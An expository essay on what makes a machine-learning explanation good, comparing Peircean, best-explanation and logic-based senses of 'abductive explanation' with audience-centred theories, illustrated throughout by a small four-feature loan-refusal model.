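# What makes an explanation of a machine-learning output good: abductive explanation, formal sufficiency and fit to the audience

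## The dispute, and a loan decision to test it on

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research aimed at showing people why a model produced a particular output. The need for such explanations predates the term. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, point to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s that already had a substantial component for explaining itself. Researchers have since developed many methods of explanation, but they don't agree on what makes an explanation good. Some hold that it must be "abductive", a word with more than one meaning. Others hold that an explanation can only be good for a particular person, given that person's knowledge and purposes.

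### What there is to explain

A classifier is a model that sorts cases into classes, such as loan approved or refused, or scan normal or suspicious. Its inputs are features, each of which is one fact about the case, such as an applicant's income band. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) writes a classifier as a function κ: F → K, where F is the feature space (every possible combination of feature values) and K is the set of classes. A learning algorithm, not a person, produces a trained classifier's function by adjusting it until its outputs fit a large number of past cases.

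An output can be correct and still unexplained. Suppose a model refuses a loan to someone who would have failed to repay. The refusal was right by the lender's standards, but possibly no one can name the facts that led to it. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, discuss two sources of this opacity. A company may keep the model secret, so that only its makers can understand it, or the model may be too complex for any human to understand. A high accuracy score solves neither problem, because it compares outputs with outcomes and does not show which features produced an output.

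The word "why" is also ambiguous. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not creditworthy?" A model can predict default accurately from a proxy that does not contribute to it, so applicants may learn nothing about their finances from a good explanation of the model.

Explanations can also be local, covering one output, or global, covering the whole model. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) gives the example of a toy classifier for college admissions. It admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and meet at least one of four conditions: they have applied before, have high grades, have work experience, or come from a rich hometown. Hometown makes no difference for an applicant who failed the exam, but it decides the outcome for a first-time applicant who passed but has poor grades and no work experience. So "you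 failed the exam" can accurately explain one rejection without revealing the model's bias toward applicants from rich hometowns.

Three forms of local explanation are common.

- **Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its share in the output. The best-known tool, SHAP, takes its method from the Shapley value in game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treats the features as the players.
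- **A sufficient reason** is a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that loses the guarantee if any value drops out. The technical literature calls it an "abductive explanation", or AXp.
- **A counterfactual** is a concrete altered input for which the model would have given a different output. A rejected applicant might learn, for instance, that an income above $3,000 would have brought approval.

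People judge explanations in any of these forms by two standards that are easy to confuse: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does, and plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to its reader. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, separate the two with a thought experiment. If a system has a faithful and convincing explanation, and we replace the system with one that works differently but keep the explanation, readers will find the explanation just as convincing even though it is now false.

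So asking readers whether an explanation seems right cannot establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that people who could judge faithfulness by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive account of how the model reached it. If the judge wrongly believes that the account describes the model's actual reasoning, that may be the worst case, worse than an account nobody believes.

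Language models have made the problem more pressing because they produce fluent explanations of their own outputs on request. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) call such explanations highly plausible and questionably faithful. Their opinion paper argues that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, and that a faithful one may still be too technical to act on.

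### A refused loan

Consider a lender whose model has four yes/no features.

| Feature | What the value 1 means | The applicant's value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Income above the lender's threshold | 0 |
| D | No recorded default | 0 |
| G | Has a guarantor | 0 |
| P | Lives in postcode area A | 1 |

The model approves exactly when I holds and at least one of D and G holds, or in symbols I ∧ (D ∨ G). D is worded negatively, so a value of 0 means that the applicant has a default on record. Four yes/no features allow sixteen inputs. The model approves six of them and refuses this applicant.

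Real credit models are larger, and most have no rule that fits on one line. The small model is useful because a reader can check any statement about it by hand.

Here is the refusal in each of the three forms. For an attribution, count approval as 1 and refusal as 0. If all sixteen inputs are equally likely, the average output is 6/16, or 0.375, and the applicant's output is 0. The Shapley method divides that shortfall among the features. It reveals the applicant's values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far the expected output moves when each value comes to light. The scores are −5/24 for income, −2/24 each for the default record and the missing guarantor, and 0 for postcode. They add up to −9/24, which is −0.375. (If some inputs are likelier than others, the scores change, though the model and the applicant do not.)

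A sufficient reason is shorter. I=0 is sufficient for rejection because the model approves nobody with I=0. A counterfactual is the same applicant with I=1 and D=1, whom the model would have approved.

All of these are faithful. A letter that gave "employment stability" as the reason would be unfaithful, even if it sounded sensible, because the model has no such feature. Martens and colleagues use this case as their example of an unfaithful explanation in credit scoring.

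Three people now ask why the model refused the loan.

The applicant wants a loan next time, and so cares about what to change. A score of −5/24 is not much help with that.

The loan officer must decide whether to override the refusal. The officer may know things that the four features don't cover, or may suspect that one of the recorded values is wrong and need to see how much the refusal depends on that value.

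The auditor wants to know whether postcode mattered. That question can be local, about this applicant, or global, about everyone the model might assess. Darwiche and Hirth count a classifier as biased if it can make decisions that rest on a protected feature, for example by treating two applicants differently when only that feature differs. The lender's rule does not use P, but an auditor who sees only a refusal and an address in area A cannot know that.

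### Two claims about what a good answer is

The claim that an explanation must be abductive has two quite separate groups of defenders, and they would not recognise each other's explanations.

One group comes from logic. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, proposed explaining an output with a minimal set of input facts that, together with a logical description of the model, entails the output. Marques-Silva has since argued the strongest version of this position, that trustworthy AI requires rigorous definitions of explanation, rigorous computation and certified results. He argues that most work in XAI offers none of these and breeds distrust in high-risk uses.

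*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) supports the argument with a model that has two yes/no features. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is 1. When the first feature is 0, the output is −0.5 or 1.5, depending on the second. When both features are 1, the first alone guarantees the output, and changing the second would have no effect. Yet the exact Shapley calculation that SHAP approximates gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of 0.25, so anyone who reads the scores as importance will rank the features in the wrong order.

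It is less clear how often this happens with ordinary data. Létoffé and colleagues ranked features on eleven datasets with SHAP and with their own corrected tool, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed on a scale from 0 to 1. Average agreement ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of iris flowers. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which seems too strong for the irises. Still, nobody can tell from a single set of scores whether it is misleading, and that is enough reason for a logician to want a guarantee.

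The other group starts from Charles Sanders Peirce, the philosopher who introduced the idea of abduction. In *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022) treat attributions and counterfactuals as material from which someone might form an explanation, not yet as explanations. Suppose a lender's system tells an applicant that she would have got the loan at the same age with a higher degree. That may be true of the model, but she would be years older by the time she earned the degree. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen argue that an explanation also needs a hypothesis that would make the surprising fact a matter of course, and they want machines that can form such hypotheses. Their paper sets out what such a machine would need but does not build one.

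The rival claim is that an explanation must suit its audience. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) adopts a definition of XAI that begins "Given an audience". Hardly anyone would object to the weak form of this claim, since an explanation in Spanish is no use to a person who reads only English. The strong form is that what makes an explanation good depends on the audience. Schuff and colleagues argue that no definition of explanation quality can be universal, because explaining always involves someone who explains something to someone. A heat map over a text may help a developer but not an ordinary user, although it contains the same information for both. (Schuff and colleagues take faithfulness for granted and discuss only the qualities a reader can perceive, so their argument does not justify false explanations.) Sokol and Flach define explainability as a process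 that produces understanding in a selected group of people, given what those people already know. Martens and colleagues call an explanation good when it fits the mental model of the person who receives it.

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, take the idea furthest. They propose a system that answers "Why does this make sense?", whereas existing tools answer "How did the model arrive at this output?" In their lending example, the loan officer uses feature scores to satisfy the regulator, and the applicant gets a narrative, which must still meet standards of fidelity and truthfulness. For their fieldwork, they interviewed six nursing staff, whom they also observed at work, and six AI experts. This evidence supports a design proposal but cannot show that applicants would be better served.

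Whether the two claims conflict depends on what "abductive" means. If it means a sufficient reason, the test involves only the model and the input. I=0 guarantees the refusal whether the applicant, the officer or the auditor is asking. Anyone who thinks passing this test is enough to make an explanation good has to reject the audience claim, but the two are compatible if the test is only a minimum requirement.

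Peirce's meaning involves the audience from the start, because a refusal that surprises the applicant may not surprise the loan officer. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, stress that Peirce saw abduction as an exploratory activity, whereas many later writers define it as "inferring the best explanation". Under that third meaning, the audience's role depends on what "best" is allowed to include. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of the social sciences, places abduction in the mental process of arriving at an explanation, and uses the word "explanation" also for the finished product and for the social exchange in which one person gives it to another. Someone could then demand abduction at one stage and attention to the audience at another.

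Some recent work asks for explanations that are both correct and suited to their audience. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) defines an explanation as "provably correct" information that measurably helps a representative of a target group understand what is being explained. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) separates the evidence about a model from the communication of that evidence, and warns that technically correct evidence can still lead people to rely on a model when they should not, if the explanation does not suit them. Neither paper treats correctness and fit as conflicting goals, but a definition that requires both does not tell the lender what to write to the applicant.

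## Three meanings of "abductive explanation"

All three meanings involve reasoning backwards from a result to something that would explain it. The reasoning ends in a guess in the first meaning, a preferred hypothesis in the second and a proof in the third. It also matters who does the reasoning, because a lender cannot supply an abduction that only the applicant can make.

### Peirce: a guess that removes a surprise

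Peirce worked on abduction for more than fifty years and did not always describe it in the same way. The version that philosophers usually cite comes from a lecture he gave at Harvard in 1903:

- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose the lender tells the applicant that her recorded income was below the threshold and that this was enough for the refusal. This surprises her, because she has freelance work as well as a job and earns more than the threshold. If the lender counted only her salary, the low figure would be a matter of course, so she has reason to suspect that it did. She can't conclude that it did, because a typing error would explain the figure equally well.

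In Peirce's scheme, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, the reasoner then uses deduction to draw testable consequences from the hypothesis, and induction to judge the hypothesis by how many of them hold up. The applicant could deduce that, if she is right, the figure in her file should equal her salary exactly, and then ask to see the file.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out a gap in this account in 1958. Peirce called abduction the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, but A already appears in the second line of the schema, so somebody must have thought of it before the inference begins. The applicant can use the schema to decide that her suspicion about her freelance income deserves a check, but only once she has that suspicion. Anyone who wants a machine to perform abduction therefore has to say whether it must invent hypotheses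 or only select those worth checking.

For Medianovskyi and Pietarinen, abductive explanation requires invention. They start from what people can do with the output of existing tools. Someone who receives feature scores can't deduce why the features got those weights, because she has no access to the causes. She could try induction, by collecting every input with the same scores and generalising, but the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. She can, however, make an assumption under which the model's behaviour would look reasonable, which is an abductive step. Counterfactuals leave her with similar work, because a tool may return several, and she has to discard the implausible ones and decide which of the others amount to an explanation. The recipient currently has to make this choice, but Medianovskyi and Pietarinen argue that a machine could make it if its learning algorithms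 performed genuine abduction.

The first half of the argument is convincing, though they acknowledge an exception. A person who only wants to know which changes would flip the output, or who can easily try out her own inputs, may not need a separate abductive step. The second half is harder to accept because of two things they admit.

They admit that abduction produces only conjectures, which people should accept "on probation if at all". It does not produce the finished explanations that recipients want. So even a machine very good at abduction would give the applicant only a better guess that someone would still have to check.

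Medianovskyi and Pietarinen also admit that choosing among candidate explanations takes common sense, much of which is missing from the model. For example, a lending model that doesn't account for time cannot rule out advice that would take years to follow. If two correlated features are both low, it would be sensible to name them together, but a tool may report only one. Programmers can write rules for such cases, but they concede that these rules only filter existing candidates and don't create new ones. Their conclusion still leaves users to choose the final cause using their own expertise.

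Some of this has dated since 2022, because language models now write hypotheses on request. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than sixty papers on abductive reasoning, most of it by such models. Given the applicant's letter and a few facts about her work, a current model might well suggest that the lender had ignored her freelance income. It would still need her file to check, since the lender's rule doesn't cover how staff record incomes. The medical system in *Diagrammatization and Abduction to Improve AI Interpretability With Domain-Aligned Explanations* (2023) takes a more modest approach. It follows Peirce's process of forming and testing hypotheses, but only over explanations that its designers listed in advance. That may be enough for a doctor who wants to know which of the familiar diseases the system considered.

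Hoffman and colleagues leave the abduction to the user. They gather Peirce's scattered remarks into five stages:

1. Observe something surprising or interesting.
2. Generate one or more possible explanations.
3. Judge how plausible they are.
4. Settle on one, at least in most cases.
5. Keep testing it against further experience.

From the first stage, the reasoner's knowledge affects what she notices and how she classifies it. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that explanation is an activity, not a property of statements or displays, and that a system that only feeds explanations to its users will be of limited value. They recommend tools that let users discover when a system works well or badly and share what they find.

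In the lender's case, the tool could be a form for trying out inputs. The loan officer enters the applicant's values and changes I to 1, and the model still refuses the loan. The officer then changes D to 1 as well, and the model approves it. So correcting the income record alone would not get the applicant her loan, which she could not have learned from the letter. An auditor who suspects that postcode affects the decision can switch P while keeping the other three features fixed. The decision is the same within each of the eight such pairs of inputs, so the auditor can drop the suspicion.

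That works only because the model is tiny. With forty yes/no features there would be about 550 billion pairs, and an auditor who tried a few thousand might find that postcode matters but could not show that it never does. Hoffman and colleagues' essay is theoretical and does not test how well people explore.

### Inference to the best explanation

Most philosophers now use "abduction" for something closer to the third and fourth of those stages. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011), the word in its modern sense refers to the part that explanatory reasoning plays in justifying hypotheses, whereas the older sense refers to its part in generating them. Gilbert Harman named the modern version "inference to the best explanation" in 1965. John and Susan Josephson later set it out roughly like this:

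- D is a body of data.
- H would explain D if H were true.
- No other hypothesis explains D as well.
- So H is probably true.

Peirce's schema lacks the third line, so it allows the applicant to suspect both the missing freelance income and the typing error. With the third line added, she should accept one explanation only if it is better than the other.

Suppose the auditor finds that most refused applicants live in area A. Coincidence would explain this poorly and the model's use of postcode would explain it well, so the auditor infers that the model uses postcode. The auditor then learns that incomes in area A are low and that the model relies heavily on income. The original evidence hasn't changed, but the auditor's conclusion no longer follows. By contrast, adding premises to a valid deduction never makes it invalid.

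The auditor's first conclusion also illustrates a danger that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen calls "the best of a bad lot", because it was only the best of the hypotheses the auditor had thought of.

Even with the right candidate explanations, we still have to rank them. The usual criteria are simplicity, generality and coherence with well-established theories, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, none of these is particularly well understood. Simplicity alone can mean several things. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish the number of entities an explanation assumes, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can rank the same explanations differently.

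Ayonrinde and Jaburi work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal processes inside neural networks. Researchers in this field have a practical need for such rankings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite a case in which two groups analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both looked valid. They define their criteria for comparing explanations mathematically. The accuracy of an explanation E is P(x_T | E), the probability it gives to the data it was fitted to. Its fruitfulness is P(x_I | E), the probability it gives to data that nobody had when they formed it. E is "hard to vary" if it sits at a local maximum of log P(x_T | E) − k(E), where k measures complexity, so that no small edit to E would improve the balance between fit and complexity.

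The criterion of fruitfulness would help the auditor most. "The model refuses everyone in area A" and "the model refuses everyone with a low income" might fit last year's refusals equally well. A new applicant from area A with a high income and a guarantor would rule out the first explanation but not the second, because the lender's model approves that person.

Peirce scholars refuse to call inference to the best explanation abduction. Medianovskyi and Pietarinen argue that finding the best hypothesis means testing the candidates against experience, a job Peirce assigned to induction, with help from deduction. They would remove the line about rivals from the schema. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peirce never refers to a "best explanation" in his writings on abduction. But Peirce is partly responsible for the confusion. Salimi and colleagues point out that he described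 abduction in one place as forming a hypothesis and in another as choosing one. They treat generation and selection as two stages of a single process, which is a sensible way to sort papers but won't persuade anyone who thinks Peirce meant only generation.

Researchers have also turned the criteria into automatic scores for explanations that language models write. Dalal, Valentino and colleagues (2024), in *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models*, used questions that describe an event and offer two possible causes or effects. A language model wrote an explanation in support of each answer, and a program then scored both explanations on four criteria:

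- **Consistency:** whether a formal proof can link the premise to the conclusion.
- **Parsimony:** how few steps and how few new concepts the explanation needs.
- **Coherence:** how strongly each "if" supports its "then".
- **Uncertainty:** how much the explanation hedges.

Picking the higher-scoring explanation gave the right answer up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and at least 90% for people. Consistency alone was barely better than guessing, at 51 to 55%, because the models also wrote logically valid explanations for wrong answers. The models (GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2) are long out of date, but more fluent models are unlikely to be worse at rationalising wrong answers.

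Hedging was the best single predictor in several of the tests. This is a concern for anyone who wants to use such scores on letters to applicants, because a human or machine writer can easily learn to sound certain. A later software framework, *PEIRCE* (2025), still includes uncertainty among its tests for explanations, along with parsimony and coherence. Although the framework has Peirce's name, it takes these tests from argumentation theory and work on inference to the best explanation.

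Dalal and colleagues applied the scores to everyday events, where they could compare them with a correct answer. The scores estimate plausibility, so a high score for an explanation of why a credit model refused an applicant would not mean that the explanation is faithful to the model.

Human review may not be much of a safeguard either. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people and eight language models the beginning and end of very short stories, with two hypotheses about what had happened in between. The people chose correctly 78.8% of the time on average, but only 48.7% of the time, about chance, on the items that at least three-quarters of the models got wrong. The stories were not about credit, and their compilers had picked pairs of hypotheses that were hard to tell apart. But if the pattern carries over,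 a person who reviews a model's choice of explanation will be least useful where the model has chosen badly.

### Abduction as a problem in logic

Logicians and computer scientists use an exact definition of abductive explanation. A logic-based abduction problem consists of a theory T, a set H of hypotheses that one may assume, and an observation M. A solution is a set X of hypotheses from H that is consistent with T (T ∪ X ⊭ ⊥) and, together with T, entails M (T ∪ X ⊨ M). Most uses also require X to be minimal, meaning that removing any hypothesis from it would break the entailment.

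Suppose that in a simple medical theory, measles always causes a rash and so does a certain allergy. If the observation is a rash, "measles" and "the allergy" are each a solution. The definition doesn't rank them or require that anyone find the rash surprising, and an algorithm can do the whole search.

These terms can be applied to a model's output. For the refused loan, the theory is the lender's approval rule, I ∧ (D ∨ G). The four hypotheses each state the value of one feature in this applicant's record: I=0, D=0, G=0 and P=1. The observation is that the model refuses the loan.

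The set that contains only I=0 is consistent with the rule, because the applicant's own input satisfies both. Together with the rule, it entails the refusal. It is also minimal, because removing I=0 leaves only the rule, which allows six approvals. So I=0 is a solution, and by the same test D=0 and G=0 together form another. The minimal solutions to a problem of this kind are the sufficient reasons for the output.

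*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) credits Ignatiev and colleagues with formulating these explanations in terms of abductive reasoning. Darwiche and Hirth define the same explanations without calling them abductive.

### The dispute over the name

In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025) say that the term abduction is "misused" in "so-called abductive explanations". They reason that these explanations are tied to a sample, meaning one particular input, whereas abduction in general is not.

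The restriction matters little with yes/no features. I=0 covers eight of the sixteen inputs that the lender's model could receive. But an explanation that fixes a continuous feature at an exact value covers a slice of the input space that has no volume. If an explanation of a patient's heart-attack risk fixes her cholesterol at exactly 233, it guarantees nothing about a patient with 234.

Labbaf and colleagues propose "space explanations" as an alternative. These can be any formula that guarantees the class, including one that relates features to each other, such as age to cholesterol. They compared space explanations with sufficient reasons on a heart-attack model with thirteen features. On average, sufficient reasons left 38% of the features free to vary and fixed the rest at the patient's exact values, while a typical version of the space explanations fixed none. But that version was longer,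 averaging 51 equations and inequalities against about eight for sufficient reasons. Exhaustive simplification cut one version of the space explanations to about four, but took nearly 17 seconds per patient, compared with 0.04 seconds without simplification.

Létoffé and colleagues mention the "emergent controversy" over the name and reply in an appendix. They start with a logical encoding of the model and add a hypothesis hᵢ for each feature i, which is true exactly when that feature has the same value as in the case being explained. They also add a statement o, which is true exactly when the output is the same as in that case. They then look for minimal sets of the hᵢ that, together with the encoding, entail o. Any set of the hᵢ is consistent with the encoding, because the original case makes them all true at once. The solutions are the sufficient reasons, and the problem meets the standard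 definition of logic-based abduction.

The technical name is therefore legitimate. The general definition of abduction leaves the choice of hypotheses open, and the technical sense only restricts that choice, so it is still a kind of abduction. Labbaf and colleagues have good reasons to want explanations that cover more than one point, but those are reasons to compute a different kind of explanation, and calling the term "misused" is too strong.

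A better objection concerns certainty. The lender knows the rule, has the applicant's values on file and has already seen the refusal. "I=0 guarantees the refusal" is a theorem that anyone can prove by deduction, whereas Peirce's abduction yields only a suspicion. On his view, as The Commens Encyclopedia (2000) summarises it, good abductive reasoning has its own kind of correctness that cannot be reduced to deductive validity (though it is unclear whether he argued for this convincingly).

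Part of this objection is mistaken, because every logic-based abduction problem contains a deduction. In the medical example, "measles" and the theory together entail the rash. The only uncertain step is the doctor's inference from the rash to measles, because the allergy would have produced the same rash.

But the loan case has no such step. Nobody infers from the refusal that the recorded income is low, because they can read the record. All four hypotheses are true of the recorded input from the start. The two solutions don't compete either, because both are correct. The search does run backwards from output to input, as other abduction does, but no further discovery will overturn its result while the rule and the record stay the same. The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who thinks that a sufficient reason is a hypothesis in Peirce's sense, but it doesn't affect the technical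 definition.

The certainty depends on access to the model. When a model is too complex to check fully, Létoffé and colleagues use a weaker definition, which requires a set of feature values to guarantee the output only across a sample of inputs. Suppose the auditor has only these four cases, the first of which is our applicant's.

| I | D | G | P | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Refused |
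| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Approved |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Approved |

The model refused everyone in the sample who lives in area A. By the weaker definition, P=1 is therefore an abductive explanation of the applicant's refusal, even though postcode has no effect on the lender's model. The explanation is true of the four cases, but as a claim about the model it is a conjecture, and a false one. An auditor in this position should follow Peirce's caution and treat P=1 as a hypothesis to test.

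### What "must be abductive" demands

In Peirce's sense, an abductive explanation is a hypothesis that would make the output unsurprising to a particular person. According to Yuan, Lim and Lu (2014), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, whatever conflicts with a person's existing beliefs needs explaining, and an explanation is valuable to the degree that it reduces the surprise. A lender that examined only its model could not tell whether it had given such an explanation.

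To count as the best, an explanation must have compared favorably with its rivals. Some criteria for that comparison involve the audience. Yuan and colleagues think the quality of an explanation depends heavily on the goal. For example, a doctor explaining a patient's symptoms might name the disease or the risk factors that led to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, value simplicity and their other criteria as signs that an explanation is true, and the truth about a network doesn't vary with the reader. So someone can insist on the best explanation and still reject the claim that quality depends on the audience.

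In the logical sense, an explanation only has to guarantee the output and contain nothing superfluous, whoever reads it. People still decide which statements may serve as hypotheses, and someone at the lender must choose whether the letter to the applicant cites her income or her default record and missing guarantor. An explanation that meets the logical conditions may also not explain anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, virtually no philosopher of science now believes that entailment is sufficient for explanation. The applicant's letter is an example, because the recorded income that guaranteed her refusal was what puzzled her.

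An argument for one of these demands does not support the others. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* reports that people use abductive inference to find what they consider the best explanation of an event. That is a reason to consider how applicants think, but it is not an argument for minimal sets of feature values. Similarly, a proof that I=0 guarantees the refusal does not help the applicant find out why the lender recorded her income as it did.

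## Finding out which question the audience is asking

The applicant and the lender can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether the letter explained anything, because they have different questions in mind. The case for fitting explanations to their audience starts there and goes like this:

1. An explanation answers a why-question.
2. The same words can express several why-questions, and which one a person means depends on her situation.
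3. A true answer to one of these questions may fail to answer another.
4. Among the true answers to a single question, some help the asker more than others, given what she knows and what she plans to do.
5. So the best explanation of an output depends on who wants it.

The most influential theory of explanation of the mid-twentieth century left the asker out.

### Hempel's theory, which has no audience

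Carl Hempel, who set out his theory with Paul Oppenheim in 1948, held that to explain an event is to show that it was to be expected. His deductive-nomological model ("nomological" means roughly "lawful") requires a valid argument with true premises, including at least one law of nature without which the argument would be invalid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* gives the example of deriving the future position of Mars from Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and their present positions and velocities. Hempel accepted that a physicist might understand an explanation that baffles everyone else, but he didn't think this affected whether it was correct.

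A sufficient reason closely resembles a Hempelian explanation. The lender's rule takes the place of the law of nature, and the applicant's low income takes the place of the positions and velocities.

Philosophers found arguments that pass Hempel's test but don't explain their conclusions. We can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the angle of the sun, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the same angle, but that doesn't explain why the pole is that tall. Wesley Salmon's example is a man who regularly takes birth control pills. No man who does so gets pregnant, so it follows that he won't, but the pills aren't the reason.

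The definition of a sufficient reason happens to avoid both problems. An argument based on the applicant's low income and her address in area A is as sound as one based on her income alone, but a sufficient reason can't contain anything superfluous, so the address must be left out. The flagpole problem doesn't arise because, under the definition, only features can be reasons and only outputs can be explained.

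*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) contrasts theories on which an explanation is the correct answer to a question with "pragmatic" theories, on which it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. If a kindergartner asks a biomedical researcher why his older brother has Down's syndrome, the researcher's answer may be correct and the boy may understand none of it. Hempel, who held the first kind of theory, could reply that the explanation is fine and the boy is the wrong listener. The example doesn't refute him, but it shows that a correct explanation can be a bad answer to give to a particular person.

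### What a why-question contains

Van Fraassen (1980), a pragmatic theorist, argued in *The Scientific Image* that nobody can tell whether something is an explanation until they know which question it answers, and that a question's wording doesn't determine which question is being asked. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) describes the pragmatic approach as a move away from measures for verifying theories and towards the knowledge and interests of the person asking.

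The question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean different things depending on which word is stressed. If the stress is on "Adam", the audience wants to know why he ate it rather than someone else. If it is on "apple", they want to know why he chose that over the other fruit in the garden. If it is on "eat", they want to know why he didn't hand the apple back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" answers only the question about eating.

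Van Fraassen therefore represents a why-question as a triple, Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩.

- **The topic, P,** is the fact that puzzles the asker. Here it is that the model refused the loan.
- **The contrast class, X,** is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The applicant may wonder why the model refused her instead of approving her, or why it refused her and not her colleague.
- **The relevance relation, R,** settles what kind of reason the asker wants. "Because your recorded income is below the threshold" describes how the rule produced the refusal. "Because the lender wants fewer unpaid loans" describes what the rule is for.

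Someone who answers "because A" claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, that A is true, and that A is the kind of reason R requires.

The contrast class can determine whether a question has an answer. Van Fraassen discusses a man with paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If his mother asks why he has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. If everyone at his country club has untreated syphilis, and someone asks why he has paresis and the other members don't, there is no answer. Questions can also rest on a false assumption. If an applicant asks why living in area A counted against her when it didn't, she needs to be told that it didn't.

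He borrows another example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician might attribute a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to negligent driving, a carriage-builder to a defective brake block, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. In one sense these answers can't be combined, because the planner takes the brakes as given and asks what a clearer view would have changed, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and asks what better brakes would have changed. Readers of a loan refusal differ in the same way. The applicant has to take her default as given because she can't undo it, but a loan officer who thinks the default belongs in someone else's file will want to see how the result changes without it.

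Van Fraassen was less sure how to rank answers. He proposed asking how probable an answer is, how strongly it favours the topic over the alternatives, and whether a rival answer does better or makes it irrelevant. Every sufficient reason makes the output certain, so it favours the topic as strongly as possible. The lender therefore can't use the second question to choose which of the applicant's two sufficient reasons to put in the letter.

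Peter Achinstein, another founder of the pragmatic approach, saw explaining as an attempt to produce understanding in another person by answering questions, according to *Generating User-Centred Explanations via Illocutionary Question Answering* (2021). The attempt is "illocutionary", meaning that the speaker performs it by saying something, as people do when they promise or warn. On this view, a lender that accurately records its rule in a log file nobody reads hasn't explained anything.

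According to *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021), Achinstein refused to define a numerical measure of how pertinent an answer is, because what makes something understandable can depend on the interests and background knowledge of the person asking. But he thought people could follow set instructions for explaining particular things in particular settings. A lender's guidelines for refusal letters would be an example.

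### How people explain things to each other

These arguments come from philosophers and rest mostly on invented examples. Tim Miller's survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reaches similar conclusions from more than 250 publications, many of them in psychology and cognitive science. When people ask why something happened, they usually mean why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely want the complete cause and expect only one or two causes from a list that may be endless. Cognitive biases influence which causes are chosen. Explanation is also social, in that people adapt what they say to what they think the listener believes.

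Miller also found that causes make better explanations than probabilities. An applicant who reads that people with a recorded default repay less often will probably remain dissatisfied unless the lender can say why.

Miller's evidence concerns everyday explanations between people, and an applicant may not want the same from a letter about a model. It also describes what people do, which may not be what serves them. For example, people may be content with one cause out of many but need to know others.

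### Four things to find out before answering

Anyone who has to explain an output can ask who wants the explanation, what that person already knows, what output they expected instead, and what they will do with the explanation.

What someone already knows can determine whether an explanation helps them. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) imagine that Alice comes back from a work trip with a tan. Bob asks about it, and she tells him she was in Rome. Bob can infer that it was sunny there. But if he knows that it rained in Rome all week, her answer leaves him as puzzled as before, and if he already knew where she had been, it adds nothing.

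For the refused loan, the inquiry might go as follows.

| | Applicant | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already knows | Her own finances, but not the rule | The file, and perhaps facts the model doesn't use | The law and the lender's records |
| Expected instead | Approval | Approval, if the file contains a mistake | Approval for the same person outside area A |
| Will do | Apply again | Uphold or override the refusal | Clear the lender or object |
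| Real question | Which changes within my reach would bring approval? | Would the refusal stand if one entry were wrong? | Can postcode change any decision? |
| Answer | A higher recorded income together with a guarantor | Yes, whichever entry it is | No |

All three answers follow from the rule I ∧ (D ∨ G). The officer's answer holds because the applicant fails both I and (D ∨ G), so no single correction is enough.

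A job title is only a rough guide to the question someone is asking. Harding and colleagues point out that, in the road-death example, a physician who witnessed the crash and has to testify about whether the driver was distracted should not talk about internal injuries. Similarly, an auditor whose own loan application is rejected will want the answer an applicant would want. It is safer to ask people what they want to know, and what surprises them is often informative. If the applicant is surprised by the income figure itself, no analysis of the model will answer her question.

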